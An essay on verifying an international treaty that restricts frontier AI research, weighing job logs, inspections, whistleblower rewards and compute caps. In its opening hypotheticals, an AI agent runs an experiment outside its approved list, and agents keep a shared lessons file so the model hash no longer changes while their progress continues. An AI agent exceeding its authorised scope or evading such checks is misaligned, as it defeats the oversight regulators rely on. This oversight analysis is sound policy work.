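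A drug company rents 2,000 chips, and its agents train a model that predicts how molecules bind to proteins. The company has registered a list of settings that the agents may vary. One night an agent goes beyond the list and finds that showing the model hard examples first cuts training time by 30%. The inspector asks for the list, the job log and that night's code, and finds a violation because the agent designed an experiment that nobody approved. A warning would be enough. The article is arguably too broad here, since the company only wanted a better drug, but the same technique might work for language models too.

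Finally, suppose a company's research agents update their own parameters every night. An inspector who asks for the model's hash each morning gets a new one, which is enough to show that the company is breaking the 60-day rule. The company then freezes the parameters and lets the agents keep a shared file of lessons, which each agent reads before starting work. The agents may improve almost as fast, but the hash no longer changes. The file might count as software that research agents run on, and the panel would have to decide whether adding a paragraph to it is an experiment.

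### Three violators

Of the three kinds of violator Scher considers, the article works best against a known, generally law-abiding company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. Inspectors know where its buildings are, can station auditors in them, and can ask at least five employees from different divisions to sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. Scher thinks such statements would take little effort to collect but would be useless against a highly competent adversary, though they would force more people to lie.

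Dean and Larsen concede that a company's own log would not be enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure would have strong reasons to distort it. Two of the distortions that worry them most, using someone else's computing power and mislabeling capabilities work, can happen without an outright lie. They think extra safeguards could keep the error around 6%, which would still be 6,000 chips at a company with 100,000.

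Most of the article is irrelevant to a secret state project, because the government will not log its jobs or register its plans. The declaration paragraph still helps, since inspectors have to find an undeclared data center but don't have to prove what it was doing. Scher and colleagues think data centers with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to locate, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect difficulty with those below 100. An H100 uses about as much power as an average home, so a site with 1,000 of them uses about as much as a large village. In the 2025 talk, Scher also worried that governments would set chips aside before inspectors arrived, especially with a year's warning.

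Whistleblowers are probably the best hope. Scher suggests copying the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who exposes a state project would also need asylum, ideally for their whole family.

This violator becomes more dangerous over time. Gan shows that if computing keeps growing while known laboratories make no progress, a secret project reaches their level sooner. Other countries then have less time to respond, so inspections should become more frequent as the treaty ages, although that would be expensive.

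A small rogue group, such as a few academics who think the treaty is wrong, could escape the article almost completely, because nobody can reliably find a dozen chips in a basement. Scher expects such a group to make progress slowly, or through an entirely new approach to AI, if at all. The new approach is the bigger worry, because a system built without training would fall outside the article's definition of restricted research until the panel ruled on it.

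Scher informally estimates that making frontier AI research a crime under ordinary criminal law would cut the total research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. Ideological offenders may also publish their results, which would make them easier to catch, and police could pose as chip owners with computing power to rent.

### Would a cap on training be enough?

The model article requires auditors, interviews, job logs and a panel to debate cases involving startups. A critic could reasonably say that a treaty should instead cap the size of training runs and leave research alone. Miotti drafted a treaty around a global computing cap in 2023, and there is a good case for that approach. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that training computation is objective and quantifiable, and that people can estimate it before a run and verify it afterward.

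A cap is also much less intrusive. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so inspectors could require slow connections between groups of chips. The chips could still serve customers, but a large training run would be impractical, and inspectors wouldn't have to read prompts or interview scientists. Scher and colleagues agree that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous research. They call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea". In the 2025 talk, Scher described the methods for verifying a research ban as a "kitchen sink approach" and one of the plan's weak points.

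A political argument also favors the cap. Lifland and colleagues point out that a limit on computing applies to every company equally, whereas a government could use judgments about risk to punish a company it disliked. They make this point about risk assessments, but it also applies to the model article's panel.

A cap alone still allows research below it. If the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold a year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take 10^22 in a little over four years. Under MIRI's scheme, the model would go from the threshold of the ban to the size that needs no permission. If AI agents doubled the pace, so that the requirement fell ninefold a year, this would take about two years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly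 two years of progress at the threefold rate.

The parties could lower the cap every year to compensate, but they would also have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. The cap also measures less than it used to. Pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training computation when the European Union drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, but developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and training models to reason.

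Much of the case against a cap alone comes from MIRI, which wants a halt that could last for decades. For a pause of a year or two, the critic is probably right. A cap would be quicker to negotiate, and better methods would not have time to undermine it. Over ten years, it would fail unless something also slowed the research. Lifland and colleagues also warn that computing left idle under an international agreement could fuel very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. Under a cap alone, developers would also have years of improved training methods to use.

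Governments that can't agree on a definition of restricted research could start with a cap and add only the declaration and the job log from the model article. Neither requires anyone to decide what counts as research. Negotiators could also use the log to see how much of the work agents were doing, which they would need to know before writing the rest of the article.
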